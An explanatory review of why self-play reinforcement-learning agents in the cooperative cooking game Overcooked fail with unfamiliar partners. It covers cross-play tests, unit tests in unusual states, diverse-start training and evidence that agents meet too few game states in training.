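# State diversity of reinforcement-learning agents in Overcooked and their failures with unfamiliar partners

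## The game, self-play training and the test with unfamiliar partners

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which players run a kitchen. A simplified two-player version has become a common test of whether artificial agents can work with partners they have never met. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use the game for this purpose. Most of the agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, and many practise only with copies of themselves. These agents usually score well with their copies but often badly with anyone else. They may have learned habits that do not fit a stranger's. Their training may also have covered so few of the game's situations that an ordinary move by a stranger puts them in one they cannot handle. State diversity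 is how many of the game's possible situations an agent has met in training and how varied those situations are.

### The kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of Overcooked because they wanted a game in which coordination is hard but reinforcement learning still works. Two chefs move around a small grid with counters, one or more pots, a serving area, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. At each time step, a chef takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the square the chef is facing. For example, a chef who is holding an onion and facing a counter puts the onion down.

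A soup needs three onions in one pot and 20 time steps of cooking. A player then has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work. Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 time steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups delivered.

Both players see the whole kitchen, including what the other is holding. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes the original game as starting with the chefs on fixed squares, facing upwards. The rules involve no chance either, so games differ only through the players' choices. A state is a complete description of the game at one moment: where both chefs stand and face, what they hold, what lies on the counters and what is in the pots. Even a small kitchen has a great many states, though ordinary play passes through very few of them. A counter can be empty or hold an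 onion, a dish or a soup, so ten free counters alone allow 4<sup>10</sup> arrangements, about a million.

Most studies use the same five kitchens, or layouts. In Cramped Room the chefs share a space so tight that they easily collide. Asymmetric Advantages places one chef better for filling the pots and the other better for delivering soup, so a good pair divides the work that way. In Coordination Ring the chefs have to travel round a loop between the bottom left and top right corners. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) notes that play there depends on a few choices, such as whether to go left or right and what to pass over the counter. Forced Coordination separates the chefs so that neither can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a larger loop with a less obvious solution, which is passing onions across the counter towards the pots instead of carrying them round.

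### Learning by self-play

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Reinforcement learning starts with a network that plays more or less at random and adjusts it so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.

Overcooked researchers usually train agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting games with the current policy and improving the policy on those games. A limited batch of games is an unreliable guide to a large change, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that large updates can endanger what the policy has already learned. PPO therefore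 clips the update, so once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its old value, moving it further in the favoured direction brings no additional gain. Carroll and colleagues set the fraction at 5 percent. Because an untrained agent almost never completes a delivery by luck, they also gave their agents small extra rewards early in training for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and picking up a soup. These extra rewards then shrank to zero.

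In self-play (SP), the other chef is a copy of the agent or a second agent that learns alongside it. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker without any human opponents in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that competition protects these programs when they face humans, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In their small competitive example, an agent that prepares for its opponent's best reply expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the agent counts on its partner's best reply and expects 8 points, but gets only 1 if the partner blunders. A partner's mistake hurts both players, and the loss is greatest when the agent's plan did not allow for mistakes.

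Self-play also decides which states the agent learns about. Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ control the two chefs in a game of *T* time steps. Their state distribution is

$$d_{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t=s\mid \pi_1,\pi_2),$$

the average share of the game that the pair spends in state *s*. Both policies appear in the formula because both chefs' actions determine the next state. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, make the same point from one player's side: to that player, the partner is in effect "part of the environment". If neither chef ever leaves a dish on a counter, states with dishes on counters have probability zero. Replace one chef with somebody who does leave dishes about, and those states become common for both, although the other chef's policy has not changed at all.

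In self-play, an agent π learns from the states that it and its earlier versions reach when each plays with a copy of itself. With an unfamiliar partner π′, it has to act in states from the distribution *d*<sub>π,π′</sub>, which may overlap almost completely with the training distribution or hardly at all. A state that rarely or never occurred in an agent's training is out of distribution for that agent.

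### Pairing agents that never trained together

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the general problem zero-shot coordination (ZSC) in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They imagine several designers who each build an agent for the same cooperative game but cannot agree on a strategy beforehand. The agents must play well together from the first game.

A simple example is a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they pull the same one. A pair trained through self-play settles on one lever and scores every time. Agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, in which case they score nothing together, however long each of them trained. The choice of lever is a convention, since any lever works if both players choose it. Unfamiliar states can't cause this failure, because the game has only one state.

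Hu and colleagues also introduced the usual test, cross-play (XP). A researcher trains several agents with the same method in separate runs. Often the runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training. The researcher then pairs every agent with every other and enters the average scores in a matrix. Here is an invented example with three agents, where the row gives the first chef and the column the second.

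| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| B | 160 | 220 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 180 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 200. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 70. The 130-point difference is the SP-XP gap. A with B scores 180 but B with A scores 160, because the two chefs start in different places and may have different jobs.

The individual scores matter as well as the averages, because no pairing of different agents in the example scores close to their average of 70. A and B average 170 together over the two seatings, while the four pairings of C with another agent average 20. C can cook, since it scores 180 with itself, close to A's 200, and it fails only with the other two agents. The gap should also be read alongside the self-play score, because three agents that never delivered a soup would have a gap of zero.

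Cross-play is popular mainly because it needs only computing time, while games with people are slow to organise and players vary widely. Hu and colleagues called it a "cheap proxy" for play with humans. They reasoned that two runs of the same method have far more in common with each other than either has with a person, so agents that fail with each other are unlikely to succeed with people. But agents that succeed with each other may still fail with people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) describe high cross-play as necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination. Researchers still use cross-play as their main measure for comparing methods.

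The 2020 paper tested agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and can score at most 25 points. One self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but 9.15 with 20 members of a board-game club. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by the paper's new method, Other-Play. An agent can therefore do well in cross-play because separate training runs happen to produce the same odd habits, which people don't share.

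There is little other evidence on the proxy. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with various agents and found that self-play and cross-play scores predicted only weakly to moderately which agents people preferred. This finding is about preference, though, and even the points the human-AI teams scored predicted preference only weakly. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, have designed a study that would directly compare rankings from cross-play with rankings from human players, but in a spacecraft-landing game. For Overcooked, the usual safeguard is to run more than one test. For instance, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also pair their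 agents with agents from other training methods, models of human players, and people.

### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll and colleagues used human-like partners instead of cross-play. For each layout, they collected about 16 games between pairs of people and trained networks to imitate the recorded play, a technique called behaviour cloning (BC). One BC model, trained on half of the games, served as a training partner. Another, called the "human proxy", was trained on the other half and stood in for a human at test time.

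The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match the BC model's score with the proxy, while an agent trained with the BC model as its partner did much better. Part of the self-play agents' drop in score was unavoidable, because a team with a mediocre cook can't match two experts. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy itself. That agent's score showed roughly what a well-prepared partner could achieve, and the self-play agents fell well short of it.

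Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one type of agent. The pattern was the same but weaker. The agent trained with the BC model did best in three layouts and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = .01) after the researchers removed games in which people had not tried to cooperate, and just short of significant with those games included (p = .06). Carroll and colleagues guess that people narrowed the difference by adapting to the agents. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents stuck to one route to the serving area even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear.

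Two of the reported failures look alike from outside but may have different causes. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected traffic to run in one direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way. This resembles the lever example, with directions in place of levers. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human was busy filling the bottom one. This may also have been a disagreement, about which pot to use. But if both copies had ignored the bottom pot throughout training, the agent had hardly ever met a state with onions in that pot, and its network may have had no useful response.

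Carroll and colleagues saw that this second reading threatened their conclusion. A BC model plays more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes an agent to a wider variety of states. The benefit might come from that variety rather than from the model's resemblance to a human. They thought this unlikely because agents trained in a small population, which should have made them more robust, failed in much the same way. So did a planning program that works out the best joint plan afresh at every step and therefore doesn't rely on having seen a state before.

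Neither reason is decisive. The population had only three members. Carroll and colleagues could test the planner in just two layouts, and it seems to have lost many of its points because it expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible, while human play is much slower. Its failure shows that a wrong forecast of the partner can lose an agent many points even if the agent can handle every state, but not how much of a neural network's loss comes from wrong forecasts and how much from inexperience. Carroll and colleagues allowed that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance. This leaves open whether two capable agents fail together because they disagree about how to play or because one of them has never seen the situation it is in.

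## Tests of trained agents in unusual states, and training from states seen in human play

An agent's inexperience is easier to tell from a disagreement about how to play in situations where any sensible player would make the same move. Knott and colleagues put trained agents into many such situations, most of them unusual, and checked whether the agents made the obvious move. Gessler and colleagues later cited the study as showing that reinforcement-learning agents in Overcooked lack state diversity.

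Knott and colleagues mainly wanted a better way to evaluate agents, because an average score hides rare failures. An agent that freezes in one game out of 200 loses only about half a percent of its average score, but if thousands of people play with it, some will run into the failure every day. Games with human partners did not solve the problem, because people's play varied so much in preliminary experiments that the researchers would have needed huge samples to learn much.

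### Tests with one right answer

A software unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. In the Overcooked version, the input is a state of the kitchen and a partner with fixed behaviour, and the agent passes if it does the right thing within a time limit. There are three categories of test. In a state test, the right response is about the same whoever the partner is. In an agent test, it depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the current state. In an agent test with memory, the agent has to recognise from earlier moves what kind of partner it has.

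| Category | Situation | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| State | A soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | An onion or dish that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding something useless at the moment | Put it down on a counter |
| State | The agent is somewhere it would not normally be | Carry on playing |
| State | The counters hold an unusual number of objects | Carry on playing |
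| Agent | The partner blocks a dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Agent | Both chefs hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| Agent | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Agent with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's work |
| Agent with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's work |

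In one state test, the partner is holding a dish and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion for the left pot. Fetching the onion is right however the partner plays. In one agent test, a stubborn partner is carrying a soup to the serving area and will not go around the agent, so the agent has to make way. In one memory test, the human player has left the keyboard. At any single moment, a partner who has left looks the same as one who is about to move, so the agent has to remember that the partner has done nothing for a while, and then deliver the soup itself.

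The categories describe the right response, but an agent can fail to give it for other reasons. For example, an agent may fail to make way for the stubborn partner because it has rarely faced a chef who would not move. The failure would then come from inexperience with a state, even though the test belongs to the agent category.

Knott and colleagues built the tests by listing situations that seemed likely to cause trouble and turning each into concrete positions. They also watched trained agents and played with them, steering them into unusual parts of the game, and added tests based on what they noticed. They excluded any situation in which the right move was unclear. If the partner in the onion example held nothing, for instance, the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on the partner's preferences. With such cases excluded, the right move in a test rarely depends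 on a convention. Because the researchers looked for weak points, an agent's score on the tests is probably lower than its success rate in ordinary play.

Each situation comes in several versions with the chefs and objects in slightly different places, because small changes that should not matter can alter what a trained agent does. The researchers ran 50 trials of each test and used the share of successes as the score. They had developed their approach on Carroll and colleagues' layouts, so they designed four new ones for the main experiments to avoid tuning the tests to familiar layouts. Bottleneck has a corridor wide enough for only one chef at a time. Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the best route for carrying things runs through the middle, where there is usually space for only one chef. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach, but the chefs must go around them to get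 to everything else.

To check the tests, the researchers ran a hand-designed planning program at its most capable settings. It passed 86 percent of the state tests, 95 percent of the agent tests and 75 percent of the memory tests. The tests are therefore passable, at least for a player that works out what to do from the rules rather than from practice. The 75 percent is surprising because the planner has no memory, apart from a rule that makes it move at random when it has been stuck for some time. However, a chef that always does the most useful job available will often take over an absent partner's work without noticing the absence, so the memory tests are a weak measure of whether an agent recognises its partner.

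### How the human models and trained agents scored

Knott and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, phasing out self-play during training and having each agent learn to cook with one or more models of human players. The agents' networks were recurrent, meaning that they carry information from one time step to the next and can in principle remember what a partner has done. The team trained each type of agent five times, with different random seeds.

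Knott and colleagues used two kinds of human model. The first were clones like Carroll and colleagues' BC models. For each new kitchen, the researchers collected games between pairs of people online, removed those in which the players did not seem engaged, and kept 28 to 31. The second was a "theory of mind" model, named after the psychological term for reasoning about what others know and want. It is the planning program the researchers used to check the tests, with settings that make it play more like a person. At each step it lists the jobs to be done, chooses one and picks a move towards it. The settings control how far ahead it plans, whether it takes its partner's likely next job into account, how often it pauses and how readily it steps aside after a collision. The researchers fitted these settings to the human games.

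No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent on the tests. The table below shows the human models' own scores, averaged over the four kitchens. The last column gives the average reward with 20 validation partners, which were ten clones trained on a separate half of the human games and ten planners with hand-picked settings.

| | State tests | Agent tests | Memory tests | Reward with validation partners |
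|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cloned human model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The two models earned similar rewards, between three and four soups a game, but the planner passed almost four times as many state tests, a difference that reward alone would not have shown. This may be because the planner can work out a reasonable move in any state, while the clone has learned only from the states in a few dozen games. Once a small error takes the clone to a state the recorded players never reached, its next choice is likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

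The clones may fail some tests because they rarely move. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), clones trained on the small set of human games stay in one place most of the time. Carroll and colleagues made their clones take a random action after more than three steps in the same position. A chef that rarely moves will fail a timed test even in a familiar state. Knott and colleagues' ten situations have no matching set of ordinary ones, so a low score can reflect generally poor play or trouble with unusual states.

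The clones also give a limited picture of human partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with the people they imitate in three of the original layouts, measuring each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put in the pots. The clones' games did not cover the full range of the human games. Training or testing an agent with clones will therefore miss some of the ways people divide the work.

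### Starting games in the middle of human play

Knott and colleagues suspected that their agents failed because they had explored too little. Once an agent finds a good way to earn reward, it has little incentive to try other parts of the game. They therefore began each training game in a state sampled from the recorded games between people, a method they called "diverse starts". A game might begin with two onions in a pot, a dish on a counter and one chef halfway across the room. The agent and its training partner play from there, and the agent still learns from reward rather than by imitating the people's moves.

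Suppose *H*(*s*₀) is the probability of starting in state *s*₀, and *d*<sub>π₁,π₂</sub>(*s* | *s*₀) is the share of the game that the pair π₁ and π₂ spends in state *s* after that start. The pair's state distribution in training becomes

$$d^{H}_{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s)=\sum_{s_0}H(s_0)\,d_{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s\mid s_0).$$

The recorded games determine only *H*. The two policies determine what happens after the first step, so the agent sees many new situations but may soon steer each game back to familiar ones.

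Diverse starts raised scores on both the state tests and the agent tests, in all but one combination of test category and type of human model. But the reward with validation partners stayed about the same for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with planners. These results are averages over the four kitchens. Center Pots was an exception, because diverse starts there lowered the agent-test scores of agents trained with planners.

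Knott and colleagues concluded that training agents from diverse starting states makes them more robust but lowers their reward. They compared this with image classifiers, which can become less accurate on ordinary pictures when trained to resist misleading ones. An agent with limited training time and a small network may learn to handle unusual positions but handle common ones less well. The experiments did not test this explanation, and the trade-off may not be general, since the agents that trained with clones became more robust without losing reward.

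The researchers also doubted whether games between two people supply the right starting states for training. Two people may reach situations that a person and an agent rarely would, and vice versa, so diverse starts could prepare an agent for states it will not meet. Gessler and colleagues later took their starting states from games between separately trained agents instead.

Even so, the improvement is better evidence about state diversity than the failures are. Agents with and without diverse starts differed in where their training games began, so the starting states must have caused the difference in test scores. Part of the gain may still have come from something other than familiarity with particular states. An agent normally reaches the middle of a game with a memory of how it got there, but a test starts it there, presumably with its memory blank. Agents with diverse starts had practised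 starting this way. No trained agent passed more than 65 percent of the tests, so the human states did not remove most of the weaknesses being tested.

Without diverse starts, agents trained with a single planner did better on the state tests than agents trained with a single clone, although their rewards with validation partners were nearly identical. With diverse starts, this advantage disappeared on average, though the planner-trained agents remained slightly ahead in Center Objects and Room and fell behind in Bottleneck. Knott and colleagues guess that training with the planner had provided some of the same robustness as diverse starts. If so, the planner was a better training partner partly because it exposed the agent to more states.

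### Training with many human models

The researchers also trained an agent with a population of 20 models cloned from human play, picking one at random for each training game. They hoped this would prepare the agent for differences between people. But they had too few games from each person to train a separate model for each, so all 20 learned from the same set of games and differed only in their random seeds.

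Agents trained with 20 clones did better on all three categories of test and earned more reward than agents trained with one, even though the clones varied only modestly. Training with 20 planners usually had no effect or made things worse, although the researchers had chosen the planners' settings by hand to be as different as possible while still resembling people. With diverse starts, the damage was especially clear in Center Pots, where agents trained with the planners did badly on the memory tests and in reward.

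Knott and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that the planners differed too much for the agent to learn to work with all of them, and that a larger network or longer training might help. To check this explanation, they trained agents with each of the 20 planners separately in Counter Circuit. The results varied greatly between planners, which they took as support for it.

The same result supports the simpler explanation that some of the planners were poor training partners. The single planner in the main comparison had the settings that best fitted human play, while the population contained planners with quite different settings. Going from one planner to 20 therefore changed the quality of the partners as well as their number. Variety alone is unlikely to be the cause, because larger populations of planners, up to 500, slowly improved every measure. Planners with random settings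 also did better on average than the hand-picked ones, although in Bottleneck the hand-picked ones were clearly better on two measures.

A mixed population of ten clones and ten planners did about as well on the tests as 20 clones. It earned more reward, but the validation partners were also half clones and half planners, which gave it an advantage in that comparison. The extra reward came entirely from Bottleneck. Knott and colleagues got their best results with the mixed population but described their conclusions about particular training methods as preliminary.

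### Plates on the counters

Carroll and colleagues put their agents on a web page where anyone can play with them. Knott and colleagues reported that irrelevant dishes on the counters could make these agents fail. Gessler and colleagues saw the same failure when they examined the published agents, and describe it in more detail.

The failures occurred even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout, where either chef can do every step of making a soup. When a human player put plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put an onion on a counter and picked it up again. Some of the agents had trained through self-play, some in a population and some with a human model, so training with a more human-like partner had not prevented the failures.

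This is hard to explain as a clash of conventions. The extra plates took up counter space, but the agent could still fetch onions, fill the pot and deliver soup without its partner's help. It did not have to guess which of several equally good plans the person had in mind. A player who understood the game in general would have ignored the plates or used one of them.

The evidence is informal, though. Gessler and colleagues do not report how many games they played, how many plates it took to stall an agent, or how often each type of agent stalled. People trying to cook also don't usually fill the counters with plates. The observation shows that a harmless change can disable an agent, but not how often such changes spoil games with ordinary partners.

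### From failure to inexperience

Gessler and colleagues' summary of the 2021 study goes beyond what was measured. Knott and colleagues tested whether agents responded well in unusual states, but they did not record which states the agents had encountered in training, so they could not compare an agent's success in a state with how often it had encountered that state.

An agent can also fail in a state it has visited. It may have been there too rarely to learn anything, or the reward for a good move may have come too late for training to connect the two. Its network may also treat two different situations as the same. PPO makes some of these problems more likely because it learns from games played with the current policy. An agent may learn to handle stray dishes early in training, when both chefs still move almost at random, and lose the skill later, when stray dishes no longer appear. A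 count of every state this agent visited would overstate its experience, because it would include the wide variety of states from early training as well as the narrow set it met towards the end.

Inexperience with unusual states is still the best explanation for much of the pattern. The agents could cook, the planner's results showed that the tests could be passed, and training from different starting states improved the scores. But the main experiments tested agents trained with human models, while the usual claim about narrow experience is about self-play, which probably offers even less variety.

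### Attempts to measure which states agents visit

A more direct test would compare the states that occur in self-play training with the states in which the same agents fail with unfamiliar partners. No published study appears to have done this for Overcooked, either with counts of distinct states or with heat maps, but several have made related measurements.

A count of exact states would treat two positions as different even if only an irrelevant onion had moved. In *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how familiar a state is from the network's outputs. They have a trained "teacher" agent advise a "student" that is learning a related task, such as a different recipe in Overcooked, but only in states that seem familiar to the teacher.

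A policy network first produces a number for each action and then converts these numbers into probabilities. If *f*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) is the number for action *i* in state *s*, and *T* is a positive constant, the familiarity score is

$$\phi(s)=T\log\sum_i e^{f_i(s)/T}.$$

The score can differ widely between two states even when the agent gives its actions the same probabilities in both. With six actions, for example, the outputs (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10) both give the first action a probability of about 60 percent, but with *T* = 1 the first set scores about 2.5 and the second about 12.5.

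Deng and colleagues give a mathematical argument for linking the score to visits. When training updates the network after action *a*, the score in that state changes by approximately

$$\Delta\phi(s)=\frac{\eta A(s,a)}{T}\left[\pi_a-\sum_j\pi_j^2\right],$$

where η is the size of the update, *A*(*s*, *a*) is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state, and π<sub>j</sub> is the probability of action *j*. The bracket cannot be negative if *a* is the most probable action. Near the end of successful training, the agent nearly always takes its best action, so updates tend to raise the score in the states it visits.

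The argument does not cover states the agent has not visited, which can score high or low. Deng and colleagues therefore add a term to the teacher's training that pushes the scores of familiar and unfamiliar states apart. Without that term, a high score is only weak evidence that the agent has visited a state. A score like this could show whether agents in cross-play fail mostly in states that are unfamiliar to them, but Deng and colleagues developed it for transfer between tasks.

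*Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports how much individual features of the state varied while agents trained in Coordination Ring. It measures this by the entropy of each feature, such as whether a particular object is on a particular square. Entropy is low when a feature nearly always has the same value. Some features had low entropy, and the location of the soup was especially under-explored, because nobody can move a soup until it is ready. During training, the agents first carried soup to a variety of places, then settled on efficient routes. This fits the idea that agents see less variety as they get better. But the entropy of separate features can't show which combinations occurred. An agent may have carried soup in many places and seen dishes on many counters, but never carried soup while there was a dish on a counter.

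Kang and colleagues plotted the paths that self-play agents take and found clear differences between training runs. They also counted events in games with people, averaged over the five standard layouts. Games with self-play agents averaged 1.2 deliveries, and people and agents passed objects 0.6 times and received them 0.6 times. Games with agents trained by the paper's own method averaged 2.9 deliveries, 1.4 passes and 2.2 receipts. The low counts may mean that the self-play agents had little experience of passing, or only that the games were going badly, since a pair that keeps colliding will do less of everything. In one game in Counter Circuit, a person passed an ingredient to a self-play agent, which collided with the person and carried on working alone.

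The closest thing to a log of visited states comes from research on explaining agents' behaviour. Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, recorded 1,500 games in each standard layout and turned them into policy graphs. A policy graph maps the situations in which an agent has been observed, with the probability of each action and of what follows it. To keep the graphs manageable, the researchers described each state by ten features, including what each chef holds, whether a pot is cooking and which move leads towards the nearest soup. The features have 37,324,800 possible combinations, but many cannot occur because the chef's position fixes several features at once.

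The researchers then built agents that chose their actions from the graphs, and tracked how often these agents reached a state whose description was not in the record. Agents that always took the most common recorded action rarely did, except in Counter Circuit, where much remained unexplored after the 1,500 games. Agents that reproduced the original agent's random variation did so more often in every layout. Small departures from an agent's usual choices were therefore enough to lead outside the recorded games, even though each description covers many different states.

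Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, used the same method and found a failure in a state that was missing from the record. The layout was Forced Coordination, and the agent had trained with a model of a human player. In the game they examined, both pots contained soup, so the only useful thing the agent could do was deliver it, and it needed a plate from its partner. The partner kept putting onions on the shared counter instead, and the agent was stuck from about step 200 to step 280. When the agent finally stood next to the serving area with a soup, there was an onion on the counter in front of it. It spent the rest of the game holding the soup, trying to interact with the onion and turning from one direction to another.

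No state with that description had occurred in the 1,500 recorded games, which lasted up to 400 steps each. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear because onions left there stop the partner from passing plates. It had probably never seen an onion there while holding soup, so its habit of clearing the counter kept it from delivering the soup. As the state-diversity explanation predicts, a partner's unhelpful behavior led to an unfamiliar state, in which an agent that knew how to deliver soup failed to do so. However, this is a single game, and the researchers had records only from after training, so they could only infer that the agent had not met the situation during training.

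## How experience of few states can make a partnership fail

According to the state-diversity explanation, many partnerships fail much as that game in Forced Coordination did. Self-play settles on a routine, and training then covers little else. A new partner with slightly different habits leads the agent into states where its network has never learned what to do. Each step has some evidence, though much of it comes from simpler games or single-player tasks.

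### Why a fixed routine is enough in self-play

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) point out in *SMACv2* that in a cooperative game with a fixed start and no randomness, like the original Overcooked, an open-loop policy can be as good as any other. An open-loop policy chooses each action using only the time step and the player's number, while a closed-loop policy also uses what the player observes.

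To see why, take a best possible pair of policies that involves no randomness, let it play one game, and write down both chefs' actions. The rules of the game amount to a function *f* that gives the next state:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t).$$

Two players who start in the same state and repeat the list of actions will therefore pass through the same states and earn the same reward, without looking at the kitchen. In a game of 400 time steps, the pair has to act well in at most 400 states, and how it would act in any other state doesn't affect its score.

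Ellis and colleagues tested how well such blind play works in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one army unit. They trained some agents with the usual observations and others with only the time step and their own number. The blind agents did worse overall, but in several battles they won as often as the agents with observations. They failed to learn a good policy in only four battles.

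Ellis and colleagues did not run this test in Overcooked, and they showed only that a fixed list of actions is enough, not that agents learn one. Overcooked agents can see the kitchen, and PPO samples their actions from the policy during training, so they get some practice at recovering from their own small deviations. But self-play gives them no reason to learn more than that. A memorised list works only if the partner follows the other half of it, so a partner who is one step late can make the rest of the list useless.

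### What training leaves uncorrected

The variety of states that agents meet early in training does not last. Once a routine starts to deliver soup, each update makes the actions in that routine more likely, so the next batch of games contains more of the routine and less of everything else. In simplified form, the update that self-play makes to the network is

$$\Delta \;\propto\; \sum_s d_{\pi,\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

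where *d*<sub>π,π</sub> is the state distribution in self-play and *A*(*s*, *a*) is again the advantage of action *a* over the policy's average. A state that never occurs has *d*<sub>π,π</sub>(*s*) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. However bad the agent's response in that state would be, it costs no reward, so no update corrects it. The response can still change, because one set of weights produces the outputs for all states, but any change is a side effect of learning about other states. It may be an improvement or the opposite.

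The counters illustrate how many states training can leave out. Each free counter has four possible contents, so *k* free counters have 4<sup>*k*</sup> arrangements. In Cramped Room, the chefs can reach five free counters, which have 1,024 arrangements. A pair that carries everything straight to where it is needed sees only the arrangement in which all the counters are empty. In Counter Circuit, the chefs can reach 16 free counters, which have about 4.3 billion arrangements. A pair that uses only one counter, to pass single onions across, sees two of them. Kang and colleagues trained most of their agents for 30 million time steps. Even if every step had brought a new arrangement, an agent would have seen less than 1 percent of those in Counter Circuit.

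These counts exaggerate the problem, since no player needs to see every arrangement. Somebody who has dealt with a dish on one counter will know what to do with a dish on another. Neural networks can generalise like this too, and the first layers of the network that Gessler and colleagues used help by applying the same small filters to every part of the kitchen. However, a network needs varied training to generalise. If the counters were empty in all of the agent's recent training, it has had little chance to learn that a dish on a far counter doesn't matter.

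### From a small difference to a standstill

Suppose an agent always finds three onions in the pot when it comes back with a dish. Its new partner takes a slightly longer route, so there are only two. The agent only has to wait a moment, but it may never have held a dish in front of an unfinished pot. Gessler and colleagues argue that agents with similar strategies can fail together because of such differences in movement or timing.

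An experiment with simulated robots shows how much harm unfamiliar states can do even without a partner. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control four kinds of robot. One agent started each run, and another agent, trained separately on the same robot, took over in the middle. They used only runs in which the first agent did well, and checked that it rarely fell when it continued from the same states itself.

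With Humanoid, a two-legged robot, PPO agents fell in 3.9 percent of trials when they continued from their own states and in 81.6 percent when they took over from another PPO agent. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture, and a two-dimensional plot of the states that six agents visited showed almost no overlap. Such plots can exaggerate the separation between groups, but the difference in fall rates is clear. Conflicting conventions could not have caused the falls, because only one agent acted at a time.

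Unfamiliar states did far less harm to Ant, a four-legged robot that is hard to knock over. PPO agents fell in 1.0 percent of trials started from their own states and 3.5 percent of those started from other PPO agents' states. The harm therefore depends on how hard it is to recover as well as how unfamiliar the state is. Recovery is easier in Overcooked than in Humanoid, since a chef can't fall over and a wasted move loses only a little time.

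The greater danger in Overcooked is that a wrong move leads to another unfamiliar state, where the agent's next move is no more reliable. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance at each step of leaving the states it knows, and never returns to them. The chance that it is still in a familiar state is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent, after 100 steps, and less than 2 percent by the end of a 400-step game. If the agent could return within a few steps, the same 1 percent chance would hardly affect the score.

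A wrong move can also leave the state unchanged. Gessler and colleagues' agents in the original layouts had no memory, so their networks gave the same action probabilities for the same input. If such an agent walks into a counter while its partner waits for it to move, the next state is identical, except perhaps for a cooking timer, and the agent is likely to repeat the move. An agent that always took its most probable action could stay there for the rest of the game. If it instead samples from its action probabilities and the useful action has a probability of 1 percent, it will need 100 steps on average to get away, which is a quarter of the game. An agent can also get stuck alternating between two states, by putting an onion down and picking it up again. This would explain how plates on the counters stalled some of Carroll and colleagues' agents.

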